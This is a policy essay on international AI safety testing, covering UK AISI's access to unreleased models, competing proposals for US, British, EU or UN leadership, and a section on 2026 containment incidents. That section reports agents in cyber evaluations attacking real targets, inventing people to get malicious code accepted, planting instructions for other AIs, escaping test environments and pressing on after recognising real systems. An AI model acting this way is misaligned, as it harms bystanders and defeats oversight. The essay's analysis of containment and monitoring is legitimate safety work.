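The evidence for the reversal is thinner than the evidence for the request. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relied entirely on the Telegraph and had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also relied on the Telegraph, which credited the reversal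 to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 13 October another Reuters story stated the reversal as fact without naming a source.

According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan confirmed on the record on 12 October that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had resumed sharing. UK AISI's later testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch is better evidence about OpenAI. Neither fact shows whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

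### Testing by consent

The developer's consent may not be enough for a foreign tester, because the developer's own government can influence it. None of the reports describe the September request as a legal order. But three months earlier the administration had used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, so the company had good reason to take the request seriously. Britain had no legal means to insist, because UK AISI tests only by consent. The European Union can legally demand access, but it would still have to use that power against American companies.

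The Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico reported the request, and a new law would have taken far longer. UK AISI has also had about three years of early access by consent. But the reversal gave Britain no right of access to the next model. Narayan said a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Unequal access to unreleased models limits what a shared testing standard could achieve. Two institutes could agree on every detail of a protocol, yet one might have no model to test. If the second institute received the model only after the first had finished, the developer might have changed it in between, and the two results would describe different versions.

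### UK AISI's incident in July

The American official who spoke to Politico did not mention containment, the measures that keep a model under test from acting on outside systems. It would have been an obvious argument, because UK AISI had a serious containment failure eight weeks earlier.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across seven frontier models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

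In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to make them run malicious code, and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and left account credentials, which agents in later runs found and used.

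Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the institute described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and said such behaviour had until recently been largely theoretical. The institute is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This matters for judging the models, because an agent that knowingly attacks a stranger is more worrying than one that mistakes the stranger for part of an exercise, though both put the stranger at equal risk.

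The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as an attacker would, and had switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents did not break out of a sealed environment. The failure was partly one of design, because they had a way to reach outsiders and the institute had not foreseen how they would use it.

AISI had already thought about related risks. In March 2026, it introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run them. A month later, it reported that an open-source agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If an institute with this much experience was surprised in July, a newer one with a smaller staff probably would have been too.

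The figure of 10 runs in 122 understates the problem for the worst model. If the institute divided its runs evenly, each model had about 17. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions account for at most two of the affected runs, so Mythos 5 must account for at least eight, or about half of its runs. The other five models took no such action. If the institute had tested only those five, it would have concluded that the set-up was safe, so testers cannot assume that containment that worked for one model will work for the next.

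The institute's security team contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July. The runs had started on 25 July, so an early action could have gone unnoticed for up to three days. Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions had failed and that the institute had caught and stopped them quickly. The institute, however, reported that the most serious attempts failed but that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. The project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, stopped the malicious code.

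### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal cyber evaluation. The agents also compromised accounts at other online services. Unlike UK AISI's agents, they had escaped from their test environment.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Irregular, the private firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, had supplied the test environment. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. Help Net Security reports that the three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then concluded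 that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, although Anthropic thought that even that model had gone too far.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 at UK AISI. This difference is weak evidence about which models or testers are safer, because UK AISI's agents all had internet access by design, whereas most of Anthropic's runs presumably offered no route to the internet, so the models in those runs had no chance to misbehave in this way.

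OpenAI reported a similar fault in Irregular's environment. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic weakness in a real website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Irregular told OpenAI that it had dealt with the faults and added safeguards. Few firms do this kind of work, so errors at one can affect several developers.

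In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that a model from OpenAI, an American company, had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The same could happen to any country with computers on the internet, so even governments that never test a frontier model have an interest in how others contain theirs.

### UK AISI's remedies

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Each change addresses a weakness that the July incident exposed, and each probably has a drawback.

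| Change | Weakness in July | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter controls on internet access | Agents could reach real targets | Models lose tools that a real attacker would have |
| Monitoring of runs as they happen | The institute may have missed early actions for days | Long runs need constant supervision |
| A reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments | The set-up did not allow for agents acting against outsiders | Old and new scores may not be comparable |

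The effect of internet restrictions on test scores matters most for international testing. UK AISI gave agents internet access to bring out their full ability, so a tester that restricts access may report a lower score for the same model. If the British institute blocked the internet and the Japanese one allowed a short list of websites, they could reach different results, and a reader would need to know about the restrictions to understand why. A reporting format should therefore include the containment measures as well as the token budget and the number of runs.

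The institute called these changes the first phase and said that it could resume most of its evaluations, which implies that some were still on hold. It has since completed at least one demanding test, Zero Energy, with the developers' safeguards off. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project and of the lessons for oversight.

Better containment limits the damage but does not make models less inclined to act this way. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Studying this behaviour in simulations is safer because no outsider can be hurt, but the evidence is weaker if the model recognises the simulation, as agents in the Network's third exercise sometimes seemed to.

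### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also wanted independent oversight and said that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked everyone who develops or tests such models to adopt strict containment immediately.

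David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that the signatories were concerned about models breaking containment during tests, and that they had talked to people in both AI and computer security before drafting the letter. Its remedy therefore deals with how developers and testers contain a model, and would apply even to models they never release.

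Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and did not sign the letter, had already argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk. The letter concedes much of this, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. LeCun's argument is a good reply to anyone who cites the summer's events as proof that AI threatens humanity, but it is a weak objection to containment standards, which are meant to prevent engineering failures.

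The two sides may differ more over how long good engineering can keep up with the models' abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from an organisation concerned with AI risk, predicts that robust containment will probably take years, while those abilities grow much faster. The incidents do not settle the question. An ordinary set-up error caused the cases at Irregular, and better checks could have prevented them, but OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them.

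Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, raised the other objection four days before the letter appeared, when she told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true for developers that sell models in Europe. But the summer's incidents also involved a British government institute and a private testing firm, and a law aimed mainly at suppliers might not cover how those two contain a model. A country outside the EU would also have to rely on European officials to protect it.

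The proposed registry would help testers learn from each other's mistakes, but its value depends on what they are required to report. CNA describes a registry of "significant" incidents, while BetaKit says that the letter asks for every incident involving a containment failure. Under the narrower rule, a tester might decide that one exploited website did not count. Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through its old runs, so a reporting requirement would achieve little unless testers also had to look for incidents. Testers would also need some protection, because developers could otherwise penalize honest reporting by no longer sending models to institutes that report failures.

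The United States has begun to address incident reporting, but only domestically. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Federal guidance a week later still described reports to CAISI and the NSA as voluntary. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international board that would take incident reports and regulate model testing and release.

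The letter's strictest demand is that frontier models should at first be "air-gapped", which means running them on computers with no connection to outside networks. This would make testing harder for foreign institutes. An institute could not use a private interface from an air-gapped laboratory, because the interface needs a connection to the developer's servers. It would need the model's weights, which are what developers have most to fear from sharing. The institute could instead send staff to an isolated site run by the developer, but they would then depend on the company's equipment and cooperation. It could also accept a single, closely monitored connection that reaches only the developer. This would be less secure than a true air gap, but much more restricted than the internet access that UK AISI's agents had in July.

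## The argument for American leadership, premise by premise

The four main proposals for American leadership in testing all appeared within four months of the June 2026 export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Three came from frontier AI companies or their chief executives, and the fourth from a policy analyst.

### The four proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international forum at a lunch with heads of government during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He developed the idea in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led body of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, analyse what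 models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls access to models and markets the plan's leverage, so a country that rejected the rules could presumably lose access. Altman cites aviation safety, international finance and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents. His plan is the least detailed of the four, and press accounts mention no specific tests or source of money.

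On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for Wall Street. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

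Hassabis's body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around guardrails, and signs of deception. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever the model came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would start work before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a body of this kind.

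OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, asks the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. Much of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on the existing AI safety institutes. The standards could cover progress towards self-improvement, human oversight of automated research, and incident reporting on a common severity scale. OpenAI says they would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

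Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for compulsory safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief of global affairs, writes that advanced AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". The two positions are compatible if the international standard provides the measurements and national law makes the rules compulsory.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, is the only one of the four proposers who does not speak for a frontier developer. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported an acute threat, such as a serious jailbreak,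 the agency would have 72 hours to check the report against the results it already held. It could then order a temporary remedy, but the order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

Rasser would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a high-risk ability with weak safeguards could lead to temporary limits on access. Courts could review the agency's decisions. Rasser would have Congress fund the agency from the federal budget to avoid capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

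| Proposal | What it would test | Who would pay | What would be compulsory | How other countries would join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's forum | Capabilities and risks, without details | Not specified | Following the rules, as a condition of access | By taking part and following the rules |
| Hassabis's standards body | Cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities; deception and evasion of guardrails | Mostly industry | Nothing at first; later, a pass before deployment in the US | No formal route; the American tests would be a starting point for shared standards |
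| OpenAI's technical standards | Frontier capabilities and progress towards self-improvement | Not specified | Nothing, unless a government wrote the standards into law | Through their institutes, with each government deciding on adoption |
| Rasser's agency | Security risks before release, and jailbreaks reported later | Congress | A 30-day review before release | By mutual recognition first, then common test standards, then aligned export controls |

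The proposers mean different things by leadership. Under Altman's plan the United States would head a forum, and under Hassabis's it would control entry to a market. OpenAI's September post proposes that the country organise the drafting of standards, and Rasser wants it to build a regulator that allies trust enough to accept its results. An objection to one plan may therefore not apply to the others.

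### The argument they share

None of the proposers sets out the whole argument, but together they rely on five claims:

1. Frontier models and the harm they do cross borders, so separate national tests leave gaps and duplicate work.
2. A good testing standard needs access to the leading developers and classified knowledge of threats.
3. The United States has most of both, and a market that developers cannot give up.
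4. Other countries would adopt the standard it set.
5. Without American leadership, rules will fragment or a rival will set them.

The claim about adoption matters most. Even if the United States had the best testers in the world, a standard it wrote would not be recognised in the relevant sense unless others used it.

### Do separate national tests leave gaps?

Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, and warns that a failure could do harm far from where the developer works. In a small example of this, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government site. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports OpenAI's argument that countries cannot easily compare risks if they evaluate models and define incidents differently.

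The claim about duplicate work is weaker, because some duplication is useful. In the Network's pilot, three institutes tested the same model and found faults in their software only because their scores disagreed. Repeating a test also takes little work compared with building one. Most of the waste would come from several countries each building a range like Zero Energy. They could avoid this by sharing ranges while still running the tests separately.

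Developers' complaint about delay is stronger. If six governments each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, its release would slip by about six months, whereas testing it at the same time would take only 30 days. That is a good reason to agree on a timetable, but any coordinator the governments trusted could arrange one.

Some gaps would remain under any of these plans. Kahn points out that a country could build a powerful model for its military and never offer it for sale, so a test required for market entry would not cover it. The same would presumably be true of a model the American government built for itself.

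### Does a good standard need access and secrets?

Access is clearly necessary for testing closed models before release. The need for classified knowledge depends on the subject of the test.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence, which is a reason to prefer government testers to private ones. That reason does not show that the American government is better placed than the British or French governments, which have their own intelligence agencies.

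UK AISI's published work also shows how much a tester can do without relying on an American agency. Other institutes can criticise its account of Zero Energy or copy parts of the method.

The reply is that hacking is the easiest of these subjects to test openly, because a tester needs no secret knowledge to see whether the model has gained administrative control of the network. Testers may need classified knowledge to write and grade questions on biological and chemical weapons. They need it much less to decide how many times to run each test and what to report, so governments could openly share their rules for those decisions.

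Secrecy also makes a standard harder to adopt abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compares the American and European approaches. Under Order 14409, a classified threshold determines which models the US government can see early. The EU's AI Office can also demand access and evaluate models, but anyone can read its powers in the AI Act. Washington could show its threshold to a few close allies, but most governments would have to accept a rule they had never seen.

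RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, but they might become warier of it if it turned into Rasser's agency, with power to restrict their models. The agency would then need to use its legal powers to get that access.

### Does the United States have the means?

Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* quotes OpenAI's argument that the United States should lead because its AI industry is at the technical frontier and the country has a "privileged global network position" in fields such as finance, trade and defence. Rasser adds that most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and security-cleared staff for a frontier review.

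The United States plainly has the leading developers, but it does not necessarily have the leading testers. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30, less than a third of UK AISI's technical staff alone. In *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in Hyperdimensional, the former White House staffer Dean Ball said that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. He also cited reports that a stop-work order had barred CAISI staff even from communicating with other agencies for much of the spring's crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models.

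Hiring may be harder to fix than funding. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test a frontier model, so a government that turns away those developers' former employees will struggle to fill specialist posts.

Supporters can answer that the remedy is cheap. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which he compares to the price of one F-35 fighter. That is a small sum for the US government, but Congress has not yet provided the money. In August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* accepted that American leadership abroad "starts with getting our own house in order". The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. The United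 States could become the best-equipped tester within a few years, but by late 2026 it was not using its advantages.

Hassabis's plan depends most on the claim about the market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* observes that entry to the American market is the only reason he gives for a foreign company to submit its model. That should be enough for a company that sells access to a closed model, because few such companies could afford to lose their American customers.

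The risk of losing American customers is a much weaker reason to submit models for testing if a company publishes its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, almost equals the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. If Moonshot refused to submit its next model, the United States could forbid American cloud companies to host it and American businesses to use it, which would cost Moonshot some money. But a bank in Brazil or a criminal in Ohio could still download it. Chinese open models already have users beyond the reach of American rules. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it.

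The best reply is that while China's leading models lag behind the most advanced American ones, dangerous abilities will usually appear first in models that American testers can reach, and defenders will have some months to prepare. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, cites estimates that the lag is three to eight months. A common testing method would also help institutes warn governments about a dangerous open model, though it could not stop the model's release.

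So the market gives the United States real power over closed models and a useful early warning about open ones, but not control over every frontier model. That power will shrink if the lag shortens. Hassabis himself told Axios that open models could have today's cyber abilities, and pose graver biological and nuclear threats, within 18 months.

### Would other countries adopt an American standard?

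The best precedent is Kahn's example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on its decisions, and Kahn thinks a strict enough AI body could become the world's standard-setter in the same way, without a treaty. But foreign regulators can read the FDA's published reviews of the drugs it approves, whereas the threshold in Order 14409 is classified. An American AI tester would probably have to be much more open before other governments relied on it as heavily.

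Rasser's precedent is FedRAMP, a programme that lets US agencies reuse one security approval of a cloud service, but it is less convincing because those agencies all belong to one government. His stronger argument is that allies mostly use American models, so a credible American review would give them information about systems they already rely on, and mutual recognition would spare their companies repeated reviews.

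There is little direct evidence of what other governments want. Lehane told reporters after the G7 lunch that there had been "really a coalescing" among the countries, but he was describing their response to his own company's idea. Governments that welcomed the idea might still not accept anyone's test results.

There is more evidence that allies have lost trust. The June order barred all foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, even those who worked for the company, and 18 days passed before the public regained access to Fable 5. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that allies will not adopt models that Washington may restrict without warning. Rasser, who wants the United States to lead, concedes that allies are "routing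 around the United States for a reason".

RUSI connects the order with a push for independence. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of companies including BAE Systems had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Plans of that size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the order probably strengthened an existing worry. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, which would have strengthened that worry further.

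All this evidence, including Carney's reported warning, is about trust in American decisions on access, and only indirectly about trust in American measurements. A government could doubt that Washington would let it keep using a model and still believe what CAISI says the model can do.

The damage is greatest for plans that tie testing to access. Altman's forum would offer access as a reward, so its members would depend on the kind of American decision that alarmed them in June. Rasser's plan has a similar problem in its last stage, when allies would align their export controls. However, the deadlines, written reasons and court review he proposes would all have improved on the June order. OpenAI's standards require the least trust because each government decides what to adopt. They also achieve the least by themselves, since a country could help write them and adopt none.

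Another difficulty is that Rasser would have allies recognise each other's evaluations before agreeing on common test standards. The Network's pilot showed that different prompts alone can produce very different scores for the same model, so governments would be accepting results that were not comparable. They should probably agree on at least a basic protocol first.

China is unlikely to adopt an American standard. ITPro reports that China responded to a June meeting on the subject by calling for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Altman cites the IAEA to show that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. The Soviet Union was a founding member of that agency, so it is a precedent for a body in which rivals share control and gives little support to a US-led one.

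A standard without China could still cover most of the strongest closed models, but it would not be global. Narrower cooperation with China may be easier. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two countries would need to agree on what counts as such an incident, but China would not have to accept American tests.

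### Is fragmentation worse than one flawed standard?

OpenAI presents American leadership as urgent. In a passage quoted by Asianet Newsable, the company says the United States will either shape the global framework or watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" develop. Rasser thinks fragmented national reviews would raise everyone's costs and give Beijing more influence over standards.

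The United States itself provides some of the best evidence of what happens without a clear standard. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government was to approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The Commerce Secretary then warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Ball wrote that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to win it. RUSI argues that without a shared standard, each developer negotiates alone, and one that has fallen out with the government has little ability to refuse what it asks.

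These cases strongly support a written standard, but they do not show that the United States should write it, because American officials caused the confusion.

One drawback of a single standard is that every country relying on it would share its errors. Suppose an institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If all countries accept that institute's result, they all miss the danger 20% of the time. If three such institutes test separately and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real institutes share software and ideas, so their errors would overlap, and the chance of all three missing it would be somewhere between 0.8% and 20%.

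More testers also raise more false alarms. If each institute had a hypothetical 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, and a single flag was enough to delay a release, three institutes would delay about 14% of safe models. Which arrangement is better depends on whether a missed danger would do more harm than a needless delay. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, most governments would probably accept some extra delays.

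Governments could also take a middle course by agreeing on a protocol and a reporting format while keeping separate testers. Their results would then be comparable, and the testers could still catch each other's mistakes. The Network's guidance and the EU Code are partial examples, and neither depended on American leadership. Fragmentation is therefore a good reason to want a common standard, but only a weak reason for that standard to be American.

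The warning about a rival is less well supported. In a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI and offered technology and training to developing countries, according to Kahn. Chinese models could gain users this way even if China never wrote a rival testing standard. If Washington is concerned that other countries will build on Chinese models, reliable access to American ones would probably help more than a better test.

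### The proposers' own interest

OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to submit their models to the tests that they and their leaders propose. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap".

The companies could benefit too. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. A large developer would also benefit from a tester too weak to stop its releases. Some of the benefits would extend to the public. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a proposal in which OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage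 and make it easier for every developer to be careful.

Altman says standards should help to prevent concentration of power and ensure that new companies and open-model companies can compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. This would protect a start-up only until it builds its first frontier model, when it would face the full cost of testing.

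FINRA's record partly supports critics of Hassabis's plan. Kahn reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, so it may have an interest in the matter, but the lack of any label is still striking. An independent majority on the board Hassabis proposes might prevent such leniency, although the industry would still provide most of the body's money.

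The proposers' self-interest is a good reason to doubt claims that rest on their word, such as Lehane's account of the G7 lunch, but it is not evidence against claims that outsiders can check, such as where the leading developers are or how far the open models lag behind. People who would not face the tests have reached similar conclusions. Rasser wants American leadership, though he was once an executive at two AI start-ups. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer of shared standards if civil society and governments took part and the results were enforceable, but this advice is not an endorsement of American leadership.

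The companies' interest probably affects the design of the plans more than it affects the choice of country. The most revealing difference between the plans is over who could stop a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency to have the power to block models from the start, according to Axios. Hassabis would allow this only after a voluntary period, and OpenAI's June blueprint would leave the decision with the developer. According to Kahn, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones and for independent audits. Hassabis says that compulsory testing could follow once the tests are "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide this. If a body funded by the developers made that decision, the developers would have an obvious reason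 to press for more time.

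## Leadership by Britain, the European Union, China or the United Nations

The case for a common testing standard is stronger than the case for an American one, so the other possible leaders should be examined as closely as the United States. Britain has a strong testing institute, the European Union has a binding AI law, China has the main rivals to American developers, and the United Nations includes almost every country.

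### Three kinds of leadership

A country or organisation can lead in three ways. Technical leadership means building tests that other testers adopt because they work. This requires specialists, computers and early access to models. Legal leadership means having the power to make developers submit to a test or act on its result. Diplomatic leadership means getting governments to agree, including governments that distrust each other.

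One kind of leadership does not guarantee another. An institute may have excellent tests but no right to access the model, while a regulator may have that right but no staff who can build a cyber range. The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate as of early December 2026.

| Candidate | Technical | Legal | Diplomatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Strong | Almost none over developers | Good; holds the G20 presidency in 2027 |
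| European Union | Modest | Strong on paper, with little visible use | Fair; its law already covers 27 countries |
| China | Strong developers, but tests that few outsiders know | Strong, but only at home | Good with developing countries, poor with American allies |
| United Nations | None of its own | None | Widest membership, but slow |

### Britain

UK AISI has a better claim to technical leadership than any other government tester. It has more than 100 technical staff and about eight times CAISI's budget, and it publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to criticise them.

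Its most useful product for other countries may be Inspect, testing software it released as open source in 2024. A test written in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them (for example, which prompts and tools it gets), and a scorer that marks the answers. The software also logs each run. An institute can therefore change the prompts without changing the scoring, and another institute can rerun the test from the same files.

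Shared scoring code would have prevented much of the confusion over maths scores in the Network's pilot. But testers using Inspect set their own token budgets, and a bug in a shared scorer would cause the same error at every institute.

The AI Security Institute now wants to influence how developers work as well as how governments test. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute hopes to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

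Britain therefore has almost no legal leadership, and its institute is not asking for any. According to The Jakarta Post, the institute planned further tests of other companies' models after Zero Energy, but those companies will have to agree. Working by consent may at least make developers more open. Britain also cannot rely on the strength of its own industry. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the country cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers.

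Britain's diplomatic plan centres on the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. In a speech to the UN on 22 September 2026, Andy Burnham called Britain an "honest broker" and promised to make AI central to its presidency. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles that each country then put into practice. He wants global principles and standards that provide the transparency and access needed to make AI development safe.

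The comparison with 2008 is weaker than it looks because few G20 countries have a frontier AI developer. In 2008, most of their governments had domestic banks and the legal power to regulate them, so each could carry out its share of the agreement. An agreement on testing would achieve little unless the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, carried it out.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, proposing a "Manchester Compact" for leaders to agree at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control, transparency from developers (including incident reports), independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. Independent assessment is the closest to security testing, but assessors could review a company's risk management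 without running its model on a cyber range.

The most concrete promise has a shorter timetable. According to IBTimes UK, UK AISI should publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Other governments would then have a text to dispute or adopt, which would be more useful for testing than another statement of principle.

The compact may come too late for current models. In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. UK AISI gave the reason more bluntly in a letter he cited, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

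The larger obstacle is American consent, because the G20 works by consensus. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Burnham could weaken the compact until Trump accepts it, or go ahead with fewer countries, which would fit The National's description of the British aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". But a coalition without the United States would lack the government with the most power over the leading developers.

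Britain could plausibly mediate between Washington and other American allies, but China has less reason to accept its claim to be an honest broker, since in the same UN speech Burnham announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure.

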